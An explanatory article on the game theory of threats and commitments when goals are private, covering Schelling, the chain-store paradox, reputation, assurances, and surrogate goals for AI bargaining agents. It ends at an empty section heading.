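# The credibility of threats and commitments when an agent's goals cannot be directly observed

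## Threats, commitments and hidden goals

A threat is a declaration that one party will harm another unless the other meets a demand. A commitment is a step a party takes in advance that fixes a later choice or changes the incentives for it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has treated threats and commitments together since the 1950s, when its stock examples were nuclear deterrence, strikes and the sale of houses. Recent work applies the same ideas to AI systems that bargain for people or firms.

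Threats and commitments both work by being believed. A kidnapper collects no ransom if the family thinks he is bluffing, or if it does not care about the person he has seized. The family cannot directly observe whether he is willing to do harm, and he cannot directly observe how much the family cares, so each side has to infer this from what the other says and does. Here, "threatener" means the party that makes a threat, and "target" means the party that faces it.

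In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for announced harm that the threatener would prefer not to inflict when the moment came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning only has to inform, but a threat has to overcome the objection that carrying it out will do the threatener no good. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that a threat is a burden to its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise is a burden only if it succeeds.

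### The threat game

Tobias Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) reduces the problem to a two-stage game that begins after the threatener has announced its threat. First, the target yields or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

| Outcome | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target yields | −R | R |
| The target refuses and the threatener executes the threat | −T | −C |
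| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

R is what the target hands over to the threatener if it yields, T is the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, and C is the threatener's own loss from doing so. Baumann assumes that T is larger than R, since otherwise the target would never have a reason to yield.

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes as working from the eventual outcomes back to the present choice. The threatener decides last, after the target has refused, when nothing it does can make the target yield. Executing the threat brings −C and doing nothing brings 0, so the threatener does nothing whenever C is above zero. The target can work this out, so the threat is empty. The target refuses in the first stage because yielding would mean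 losing R, while refusing brings no loss.

If R is 20, T is 100 and C is 5, the target refuses, even though the harm is five times the demand. Raising T to 1,000 would not help the threatener, because the threatener's second-stage comparison does not include T. The threat's success depends on whether the target believes that the threatener will have to carry it out, not on who would suffer more. Schelling rejected the game theorists Luce and Raiffa's claim that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Someone who threatens to blow up everybody in the room over an open window will not get it closed unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

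Suppose the target yields and the threatener plans to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, the usual definition of a stable outcome. But this equilibrium survives only because the target never tests the threatener's plan. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires that every plan still be worth following at the point where its owner would have to act on it. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Selten and his fellow laureates says this refinement gives stronger predictions because it excludes empty threats and promises.

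### When the threatener's payoff is private

The argument holds only if the target knows that C is above zero, and in practice the target often does not know this. Some threateners would gain from carrying out a threat, for instance by improving their reputation, and some are vengeful. Schelling lists several ways that others can pretend. A threatener may bluff that carrying out the threat would do it little harm, or pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to itself. He suspects that the truly vengeful find this second pretence easiest. An odder option is to feign a mistaken belief that the harm to oneself would be small.

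Baumann handles this by replacing −C with a number θ (theta) that the threatener knows and the target does not. The threatener executes the threat if θ is zero or more, and otherwise lets it drop. From the target's side, execution now has a probability, p, which is the probability that θ is at least zero. Refusing means a loss of T with probability p and no loss otherwise, which is an expected loss of p × T. Yielding means a certain loss of R. The target therefore yields when

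R < p × T

and refuses when R is the larger.

With R = 20 and T = 100, the target is indifferent between complying and refusing at p = 0.2. If it puts the chance of execution at 10%, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it refuses. At 30% the expected loss is 30, more than the 20 it would lose by complying, so it complies. The size of the threat now matters, which it did not when C was known. If T were 1,000, a 2% chance of execution would be enough to make the target indifferent. But T and p may not be independent. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large only if its size makes it harder to believe, so raising T may lower p and offset the gain.

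Private payoffs can also lead to threats being executed, a problem the later proposals are meant to address. When both sides know every payoff and C is positive, no threat is ever executed. When θ is private, a target that puts the chance of execution at 10% is right to refuse, but if its estimate is accurate, it will suffer the full loss of 100 in one case out of ten. This can happen without either side reasoning badly, because the target cannot tell which type of threatener it is facing.

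### Types and beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, supplied the general method behind this calculation. He wanted to avoid an infinite regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, the first player's choice depends on what it believes about the second's payoffs, then on what it believes the second believes about the first's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi instead treated each player as one draw from a population of possible players, which he called "types". A type covers everything private to the player, including its goals, its costs and resources, and its information about others. Chance draws a type for each player according to probabilities that everybody knows. Each player then learns its own type but generally not the others'. In the threat game, chance draws θ, and only the threatener observes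 it.

A player in such a game assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, and revises those probabilities as it observes what others do. Suppose the target that starts at 10% sees the threatener take an action that every type willing to execute the threat would take, but only a quarter of the unwilling types would. Out of 1,000 threateners, all 100 willing ones take the action, and so do 225 of the 900 unwilling ones. Willing types therefore make up 100 of the 325 who take it, or about 31%. This is above the 20% mark, so the target should now yield.

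If willing and unwilling types were equally likely to take the action, the target would learn nothing from it and its estimate would stay at 10%. Announcing a threat is uninformative in this way in Baumann's game. An unwilling threatener gains R if the target yields to the announcement and loses nothing if the target refuses, so it has good reason to say the same thing a willing one would. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

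### Commitment and credibility

A threatener that does not want to execute its threat can still change its situation so that it would. Schelling describes a commitment as a surrender of choice, and a threat as a special case that fixes how a party will react to the other's action, rather than simply what it will do. A party can also surrender only part of its choice, by attaching a penalty to backing down. In the threat game with C = 5, suppose the threatener gives a third party a bond of 6, which the threatener loses if the target refuses and it then fails to execute. After a refusal, executing costs 5 and backing down costs 6, so the threatener will execute. The target sees this and pays, and because it did not refuse, the bond costs the threatener nothing.

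The bond of 6 works on a target that knows C is 5, but a target that thinks C might be 50 will still regard the threat as a bluff, which the bond makes only slightly more expensive. So a commitment that leaves an agent some choice persuades the other party only to the extent that they know what that choice is worth to the agent.

Removing the choice avoids that difficulty, provided the other side sees it happen. Slantchev describes a crisis in which each of two states may escalate. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev treats as the reasonable prediction, each state escalates with probability one fifth, for an average payoff of −0.2. But if one state first destroys its own means of backing down, as armies used to do by burning the bridges behind them, its rival will get −5 for escalating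 and −1 for holding back, so it holds back. The committed state then gets 1 instead of −0.2.

Slantchev says that the step must be both observable and irreversible. His example of a failure comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will go off after any atomic explosion on Soviet soil. The commitment is real, but it doesn't deter the Americans because the Soviets haven't told them about it.

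A threat or commitment is credible when the other party believes it for reasons that hold up even if they suspect a bluff. This is different from its being true, since the target may doubt a vengeful threatener who fully intends to act, or believe a gifted bluffer. Belief based only on the bluffer's manner is more fragile than belief based on a visible bond, because the target can realize that a threatener unwilling to act would have said the same thing.

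### Two different doubts

Either quantity in the yielding rule's product, p × T, can be in doubt. The target has to judge whether the threatener will carry out the threat, and p measures how likely that is. Before deciding what to threaten, the threatener has to judge whether the target really cares about the thing under threat, which T measures. If T is zero, the target will refuse even a threat that is certain to be carried out.

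The two are easy to confuse because writers use the word "credibility" for both. Baumann does so within a single page. In the main text, the "credibility problem" is that a threatener with a known positive cost would not follow through, and uncertainty about θ solves it. In a footnote, the same phrase refers to the target's private information about whether its professed goal is genuine, a problem the model sets aside by assuming the goal is perfectly credible. A companion note, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), also distinguishes private information, which one side has and the other lacks, from plain uncertainty about the other agent, whose extent both sides know.

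Schelling observes that the target of a threat may benefit from changing or misrepresenting its incentives so that it seems not to mind the threatened harm. The threatener may then give up the threat as useless and harmful to itself. Schelling adds that the target must show this indifference before the threatener commits itself, because afterwards it may only ensure that both sides lose.

### The surrogate goal

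A target might also use the threatener's beliefs to draw threats toward something else. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* defines a surrogate goal as one that an agent did not previously care about but adds to its existing goals in the hope that threats will be aimed at it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea.

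*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann) gives what has become the standard example. Alice wants to make money and cares even more about staying alive. Bob can exploit this by threatening to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. She replaces her utility function U, the numerical measure of how good each outcome is for her, with U + V, where V gives great weight to there being no such sphere. Bob can now demand the same money by threatening to make one. If Alice refuses and he carries out this threat, the sphere will exist but Alice will still be alive.

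The example deliberately uses an object that does not turn up in ordinary life, a platinum sphere of that exact size, so that Alice can go on pursuing money and survival as before unless someone threatens her. Baumann doubts that people can rewrite their goals in this way and thinks it is more realistic for advanced AI systems. He offers one possible human parallel, which he calls debatable. Some people are furious when a flag or a holy book is burned, even though the burning itself does the country or the religion little harm.

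*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial version. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner has handed the decision to an AI agent, and instructs it to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the competitor spending $100 on those advertisements. Burning the money costs the competitor the same amount but doesn't harm the owner. A threat to burn it is a surrogate threat, which *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines as a threat to bring about an outcome that is bad for the threatener but doesn't harm the target's original goal.

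If the agent cares equally about both goals, the competitor is indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the harmful one. As a remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. In DiGiovanni's version, the agent cares slightly more about the new goal than about the original one.

In the threat game, the surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that the target refuses and the threatener carries out, but it doesn't reduce the payments a target makes when she yields. Suppose that R is still 20, that Alice's new goals count the sphere as a loss of 100, the same as the harm Bob could otherwise threaten, and that Bob is equally ready to carry out either threat. If Alice puts the chance of execution at 10%, she refuses with or without the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal cuts her expected loss,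 measured by her original goals, from 10 to zero, because all Bob can do to her is make a sphere. If she puts the chance at 30%, she yields in both cases and is 20 poorer.

Baumann acknowledges that Alice may still hand over resources, and that these may make a malicious threatener stronger. Ideally, she would respond to threats just as she did before the change, so that Bob would be as likely to get paid and would have no reason to resist or punish it. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage over a commitment never to give in, which would harm the threatener. The target also doesn't have to work out how much the threatener could otherwise have extracted, as it would if it offered a fixed sum to be left alone. All of this depends on the threatener believing that the new goal is real. Bob chooses his threat based on what he thinks Alice cares about, so if he thinks her concern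 for the sphere is a ruse, he will go back to threatening her life.

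## Why a threatener is believed when its goals are hidden

Alice also has to judge Bob's goals. If she refuses to pay, killing her won't get him the money, so she will pay only if she thinks it likely enough that he would kill her anyway.

### How much belief a threat needs

Under the yielding rule, R < p × T, the target gives in when the probability of punishment, p, is greater than R/T, which is often called the critical risk. It was 20% in the threat game, so a threat can succeed even against a target who thinks the threatener is probably bluffing. Halving the demand would halve the critical risk to 10%.

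*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, analyses a game much like the threat game and lists four ways to make a threat plausible enough when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably to carrying out the threat, agree to forfeit something if it doesn't, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

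Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that true statements are easier to prove than false ones, so a bargainer who wants others to believe something false about his incentives can try to make it true by binding himself. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can see that any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than he is willing to pay. But the seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening, if the third party refuses, to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

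A threatener that appears irrational can be believed without a contract binding it to carry out the threat. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

A threatener can also stake its reputation. Schelling says an insurance company that threatens to sue over a car accident is more convincing than a private motorist because it will have other accidents to deal with later. Even a lawsuit that loses money may be worthwhile for the company if it makes future threats believable. For the same reason, he recommends splitting a large threat into a series of small ones where possible. A donor country might not be believed if it threatened to end all aid over a misuse of funds, but it could cut the aid slightly after each misuse, and the first few cuts would be worth making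 to make its later threats believable.

This reasoning assumes that others can learn something about a threatener's future actions from its present ones. Game theorists found that assumption surprisingly hard to justify. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits Schelling with drawing them to the subject. Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats, which the game theory of the time had assumed away.

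### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain that faces a possible competitor in each of its markets, one after another. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier markets and decides whether to enter. If it enters, the chain either shares the market or fights, for instance by cutting prices until both lose money. The chain is the threatener, and each competitor is a target that yields by staying out.

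*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses a version with simple payoffs. An entrant gets *b* if the chain shares the market and *b* − 1 if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The chain gets *a* whenever an entrant stays out, where *a* is above 1. In the table, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2. The last column shows the payoffs for a "tough" chain, which would rather fight than share.

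| Outcome | Entrant | Ordinary chain | Tough chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the chain shares | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| The entrant comes in and the chain fights | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose there are 20 entrants and everyone knows that the chain is ordinary. The chain would like to fight the first few and frighten off the rest. But when the last entrant comes in, there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market. The last entrant knows this and enters regardless of what happened before. Fighting the nineteenth entrant cannot keep out the twentieth, so the chain shares with the nineteenth too. The same argument applies to each earlier entrant, back to the first. All 20 enter and the chain earns nothing, whereas keeping them all out would have earned it 40.

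Selten called the conflict between this result and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people really behave. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how extreme the result is, since even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still be certain that the chain would share the market.

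### How a small doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational but changed what the entrants know. Only the chain knows whether it is ordinary or tough, and the entrants initially put the chance that it is tough at, say, 10%.

An entrant that stays out gives up 0.5, and a fight would leave it 1 worse off than sharing, so its critical risk is 50%. If only tough chains fought, the risk of a fight would be 10% and every entrant would come in. But with 20 entrants to come, an ordinary chain also has a reason to fight. A tough chain never shares, so a chain that shares even once reveals that it is ordinary. Every later entrant then comes in, and the chain earns nothing more. If it fights instead, it loses 1, but the next entrant still suspects that it may be tough and stays out, which is worth 2 to the chain. An ordinary chain therefore fights. The entrants can work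 this out, so they stay out because they are certain the chain would fight, even though they think it is 90% likely to be ordinary.

While the entrants stay out, the chain keeps its reputation without ever having to fight. Their estimate stays at 10% because they have seen nothing to change it.

Towards the end, ordinary chains no longer gain by imitating tough ones. Suppose three entrants are left and one comes in. If ordinary chains always fought at this point, the next entrant would learn nothing from a fight. It would still put the chance of toughness at 10%, which is too low to keep it out with only two entrants left, so an ordinary chain would lose 1 by fighting and gain nothing. If ordinary chains always shared, a fight would prove that the chain was tough and keep out both remaining entrants, so an ordinary chain would want to fight. In the only equilibrium, ordinary chains fight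 one time in three. Out of 100 chains, the 10 tough ones and 30 of the 90 ordinary ones fight. The entrant therefore faces a 40% chance of a fight, which is below its critical risk, and comes in. If the chain does fight, the next entrant raises its estimate of the chance of toughness to 25%, because 10 out of every 40 chains that fight are tough.

The next table shows the case where the third-last and second-last entrants both come in and the chain fights them. If the second-last entrant stays out instead, the estimate remains at 25% and the last entrant is certain to come in.

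| Entrants left, including the present one | Estimated chance that the chain is tough | Chance that it would fight | What the entrant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 10% | 100% | Stays out |
| Four | 10% | 80% | Stays out |
| Three | 10% | 40% | Comes in |
| Two | 25% | 50% | Indifferent, comes in half the time |
| One | 50% | 50% | Indifferent, comes in half the time |

With n entrants left, the present one stays out if the estimated chance that the chain is tough is above b to the power n. Here b is 0.5 and the estimated chance is 0.1, which is above 0.5 to the power 4 (0.0625) but below 0.5 to the power 3 (0.125). Entrants therefore stay out as long as four or more are left, so 17 of the 20 stay out and an ordinary chain expects to earn 34.

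The powers of b come from how entrants revise their estimates. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is b or less. Suppose b is 50%. Tough chains always fight, so a fight that had at most a 50% chance of happening at least doubles the estimated chance that the chain is tough. An estimate of 10% can rise to 20%, 40% and then 80%, and after that nobody will enter. So at most three entrants will test a chain that keeps fighting, however long the series. In a longer series, a much smaller initial chance of toughness is enough to deter entry. If entrants put it at one in a thousand, the chain can deter them while ten or more are left.

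Milgrom and Roberts independently reached a similar result. In their model, the chain always loses by fighting, but the entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption that the chain's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that reputation can work even if every entrant knows the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

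The threat still fails if the chain cares too little about the future. When a is 2, Kreps and Wilson's formula implies that an ordinary chain shares the market at the first entry if it values each period's payoff less than a third as much as the previous period's. Entrants must also be able to see how the chain treated earlier entrants. Schelling makes the same point about bargainers, who can stake their reputation only if others will learn both what they first demanded and what they finally accepted.

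The result also depends on which unusual types the entrants consider possible. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the entrants' initial doubts cleverly, and they say game theory doesn't help with that choice. Their model proves that rational targets can believe a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out. An analyst would need evidence about what such threateners are usually like to judge how far targets should believe a particular one.

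### When the target has a reputation too

A target can also imitate toughness. Kreps and Wilson consider a single entrant that meets the same chain repeatedly and whose payoffs, like the chain's, are private. A tough entrant gains from entering even if the chain fights, so an ordinary entrant may enter and put up with some fights to look tough, and each side then tries to outlast the other.

They solve a version in which play is continuous. If a is still 2, b is still 0.5, and each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is tough, their formulas imply that an ordinary entrant gives up immediately about 76% of the time. If the entrant does enter, the chain raises its estimate of the chance that the entrant is tough to about 32%. An ordinary player on either side may then give up at any moment, and the longer both hold out, the more likely each thinks it is that the other is tough.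 The chain has the advantage because it gains twice as much from winning as it loses by fighting, while an ordinary entrant gains only as much as it loses. Two ordinary players can still spend a long time in a fight that neither wanted. If the chain instead faces a series of entrants who each play only once, the entrants have much less reason to pretend to be tough.

### Why the target must also expect restraint

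A target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to yield. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, says that violence can coerce only if the victim can avoid it by giving in. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, says that the force of a threat depends on the probability that the threatener will carry it out if the target defies the threatener, minus the probability that it will do so if the target complies.

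If q is the probability of harm after yielding, the yielding rule becomes

R < (p − q) × T.

Suppose the demand R is 20, the threatened harm T is 100, and the chance p of harm after refusing is 30%. The target yields if q, the chance of harm after yielding, is zero. If q is 15%, yielding reduces its expected harm by only 15, which is less than the demand, so it refuses. Raising p to 60% doesn't help the threatener if q also rises to 45%, because yielding still reduces expected harm by only 15. Fear of another demand has a similar effect. A target that expects to give up 20 now and 20 again later compares a total of 40 with its expected loss from refusing.

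Many real ways of looking tough, such as seeming to enjoy fighting or to be out of one's mind, make a threatener's threats easier to believe but its promises to stop harder to believe. The chain store avoids this problem because even a tough chain never harms an entrant that stays out. Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and powerful ones to have more trouble convincing others of their restraint.

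Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, use this idea to explain why the United States, despite its military strength, often fails to coerce weaker states. A state that is likely to win a war can carry out its threats, but it can also come back with new demands. They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that American threats against Saddam Hussein in 2002–3 lost force because Washington would not promise to leave him in power if he gave up the weapons it said he had. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, in contrast, Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened against his government in 2011, arguably breaking those assurances.

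In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu, or Senkaku, Islands, which Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to a fictional 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

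Participants rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it accepted. Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable by about 0.18. A record of keeping the deal made the assurance more believable by about 0.34 points, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

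The survey supports the claim that assurances matter, but gives less support to the idea that greater power can undermine coercion. Participants were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its power increased the credibility of its threat more than it reduced the credibility of its assurance. Cebul and colleagues reply that power could have the opposite effect when a threat is already highly credible, since more power would then add little to that credibility. In their scenario, the typical participant thought there was only an even chance that China would carry out its threat.

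### Whether a reputation carries over

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain is either tough in every market or ordinary in every market, so entrants can learn from a fight in one market how the chain is likely to act in the next. If the chain's type varied at random from market to market, entrants would learn nothing from past fights. An ordinary chain would share the market, each entrant would face a 10% risk of a fight, and all of them would enter.

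Scholars of international relations disagree about how much observers can learn from a state's past behaviour. According to Cebul and colleagues, one group, including Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, emphasises the balance of power over past behaviour. Mercer argues that observers often attribute a state's conduct to its situation, and so learn little about how it will act in a different one. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue instead that past behaviour reveals a state's attitude to the issue at stake and to war in general. Cebul and colleagues agree with them, and think that crises are similar enough for states to learn from earlier ones.

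Their survey offers some evidence for it, since what China had done to Vietnam changed what Americans expected China to do to them. The test was favourable in some ways, because the two disputes were alike and participants were told about the earlier one, whereas a government would have to decide for itself which past events were relevant. Every participant read about either a good record or a bad one, so the results cannot show whether China gained trust by keeping the deal or lost trust by breaking it. Participants were also members of the public, not officials, and the survey varied China's reputation for restraint, whereas most of the debate concerns reputations for carrying out threats.

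Even writers who think reputations carry over do not expect them to last indefinitely. Cebul and colleagues cite Mark Crescenzi's finding that past behaviour becomes less informative with time. They also cite Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, who argue that a reputation is more likely to belong to a leader than to a state when the leader has unusual influence over policy, though some reputations outlast a government.

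## What a threatener must believe about its target's goals

Even a threatener with a fearsome reputation has to find something its target wants to protect. Schelling says that anyone who hopes to exploit a power to hurt needs to know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. A driver who forces his way through a junction is threatening a collision that would damage both cars. The threat works only if the other driver values his car or his limbs, and it would not work on a car with nobody in it.

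The bully acts on what he believes about the other car. If he wrongly thinks it is empty, he will stop, and its driver will escape a threat that would have worked. Baumann makes the same point about Alice's surrogate goal of preventing a platinum sphere. Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice's utility function is, whatever it really is. Alice therefore has to change both her goals and Bob's beliefs, and she can succeed at either without the other.

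### Adopters and pretenders

An adopter is a target that has taken on a surrogate goal, and a pretender is one that only says it has. Bob may believe or disbelieve either. The table assumes he threatens to make the platinum sphere if he believes Alice cares about it, and otherwise threatens her life.

| Alice | Bob's belief about her new goal | What Bob threatens | How Alice responds | Result if she refuses and Bob acts |
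|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | It is real | The sphere | Yields as often as she would have to save her life | Alice lives, and Bob has paid for a sphere |
| Adopter | It is a ruse | Her life | Yields as often as before | Alice dies |
| Pretender | It is real | The sphere | Refuses | Alice lives, and Bob has paid for a sphere |
| Pretender | It is a ruse | Her life | Yields as often as before | Alice dies |

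Judged by her original goals, Alice does best if she only pretends to have adopted a new goal and Bob believes her. She then never pays and never comes to harm, whereas if she had really adopted the goal and Bob believed her, she would still hand over money whenever she yielded. If Bob doesn't believe her, she does equally badly either way. So if Bob's belief is held fixed, pretending is at least as good for Alice as adopting.

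Baumann considers whether Alice would do better to only pretend that her goals have changed, and replies that Bob might detect the pretence. Bob has good reason to be suspicious, because a target that would never give up anything to prevent a sphere gains from saying that it would. Alice's announcement is cheap talk, just as a threatener's is. Judged by her original goals, her only reason to actually change them is that she might then be able to give Bob evidence that a pretender could not.

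### Whether disbelief leaves an adopter worse off

If Bob doesn't believe that an agent has adopted a surrogate goal, he threatens her life. Baumann argues that she still responds to that threat as she should, because her new utility function includes her original goal. The surrogate goal doesn't help her, but she is no worse off than if she had never adopted it.

This is right for the utility function in his example. When Bob threatens only her life, he makes no sphere whether she yields or refuses, so her concern about spheres doesn't affect her choice. She still yields when R < p × T, with the same R and T as before.

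The claim can fail if Alice changes more than her goals. To deal with an indifferent threatener, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to threats against its original goal. They warn that this could backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal, for instance out of incompetence. The same would happen if the threatener didn't believe the agent had the surrogate goal. If Alice used to give in to half of all death threats and now gives in to 40%, a Bob who always carries out the threats she refuses will kill her 60% of the time instead of 50%.

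An agent may also take risks because it expects the other side to believe it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would not take part in a scheme to make conflict less harmful. If the other side stays out, the agent enters a real conflict with the higher demand. Alice makes a similar mistake if she dismisses her bodyguards before Bob is convinced about the sphere.

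Bob's partial belief in Alice's surrogate goal can hurt her even if her conduct hasn't changed. Baumann notes that Bob might threaten both goals at once to make his threat as large as possible. In the threat game with R = 20 and T = 100, suppose Alice thinks there is a 15% chance that Bob will carry out his threat. Without a surrogate goal, she would refuse a death threat, at an expected loss of 15. If her surrogate goal makes her count a sphere as a further loss of 100, refusing the double threat would mean an expected loss of 30, so she pays the 20. By her original goals, she is 5 worse off than she would be without the surrogate goal.

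Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one on which larger spheres are worse. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. This should work on a threatener who already believes the surrogate goal is real. One who is unsure still has a reason to add the death threat, because it works whether or not the surrogate goal is real.

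### How confident the threatener has to be

Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* models a threatener that has no doubts about the surrogate goal and chooses whichever threat it would lose less by carrying out. The target's expected gain from the surrogate goal is p × T multiplied by the probability that the threatener chooses the surrogate threat. If p is 10%, T is 100 and the threatener is equally likely to choose either threat, the surrogate goal reduces the target's expected loss from 10 to 5.

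This example uses invented figures and adds doubt about whether Alice's goal is real. Bob demands 100 and always carries out his threat if Alice refuses. Alice can't be sure he will, and she gives in to half of all threats to anything she cares about. If she is only pretending to have the goal, she never gives in to a threat to make a sphere. Killing her would cost Bob 40.

A death threat brings Bob 100 half the time and costs him 40 the other half, so he earns 30 on average, whether Alice is an adopter or a pretender. If making a sphere also costs 40, threatening to make one earns the same average of 30 from an adopter but loses 40 on a pretender, who always refuses to pay. If Bob is 90% sure that Alice is an adopter, the sphere threat earns him an average of 23 (90% of 30, minus 10% of 40). That is less than 30, so he threatens her life instead. When the two threats cost the same to carry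 out, any doubt that Alice is an adopter makes the death threat more profitable.

Bob will accept some doubt if the sphere is cheaper to make. If it costs c and he thinks the probability that Alice is an adopter is q, he prefers to threaten the sphere when

q × (50 − c/2) − (1 − q) × c > 30,

which means that q must be above (30 + c) / (50 + c/2).

| Cost of making the sphere | Bob's average from an adopter | Bob's average from a pretender | Confidence he needs |
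|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −40 | 100% |
| 30 | 35 | −30 | 92% |
| 20 | 40 | −20 | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | −10 | 73% |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 60% |

DiGiovanni proposes this kind of discount to compensate a threatener who isn't fully convinced for the risk of making a surrogate threat. The target commits to concede to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to execute. In the illustration, α is 1 when the sphere costs 40 and 2 when it costs 20.

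A discount on sphere threats can lower the confidence Bob needs that his target really cares about spheres, but only to 60%. Even a free sphere threat earns nothing from a target who is pretending, while a death threat earns 30 from anyone. A large discount also weakens Alice's bargaining position.

She could keep the cost at 40 and refuse death threats more often, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. If adopters gave in to only 40% of death threats, Bob's average from threatening an adopter's life would fall to 16, while his average from threatening a pretender's would stay at 30. He would then threaten the sphere if he were more than 83% confident that Alice was an adopter, the same threshold as when that threat cost him 20. If he were less confident, he would still threaten her life, but she would be more likely to refuse.

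Bob's confidence may not last, either. Suppose it starts at 90%, the sphere costs 20, and Alice refuses his first threat. Bob would expect 55 of 100 such targets to refuse, 45 of them adopters, so his confidence falls to 82%. This is just below the threshold, so his next threat will be against her life. This can happen even if Alice is sincere, because a sincere adopter should refuse half the time, as she did before. A pretender who expected more threats might give in once to keep Bob convinced, much as an ordinary chain store fights an entrant to look tough.

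Bob may also be unsure how much Alice cares about the sphere. Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* models a threatener who estimates how vulnerable the target is through each goal, then threatens the goal with the higher expected utility. In one example, the threatener gets a utility of 1 − 1/x from a target with vulnerability x, so a nearly invulnerable target is very bad for the threatener and extra vulnerability soon adds little. Suppose Bob knows that the vulnerability of Alice's original goal is 2, which is worth 0.5 to him, and thinks the vulnerability of her surrogate goal is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The surrogate goal has a higher average vulnerability, 3, but the two possibilities are worth 0 and 0.8 to him, an average of only 0.4. Bob therefore threatens the original goal, because his uncertainty about the surrogate goal lowers its expected utility.

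A risk-seeking threatener would instead prefer to target the goal it is less certain about. Baumann thinks it plausible that threateners will usually be much less certain about a surrogate goal than about an original one. He also suspects that an agent adopting a surrogate goal can raise a threatener's average estimate more easily than it can reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

### When threateners judge by the population

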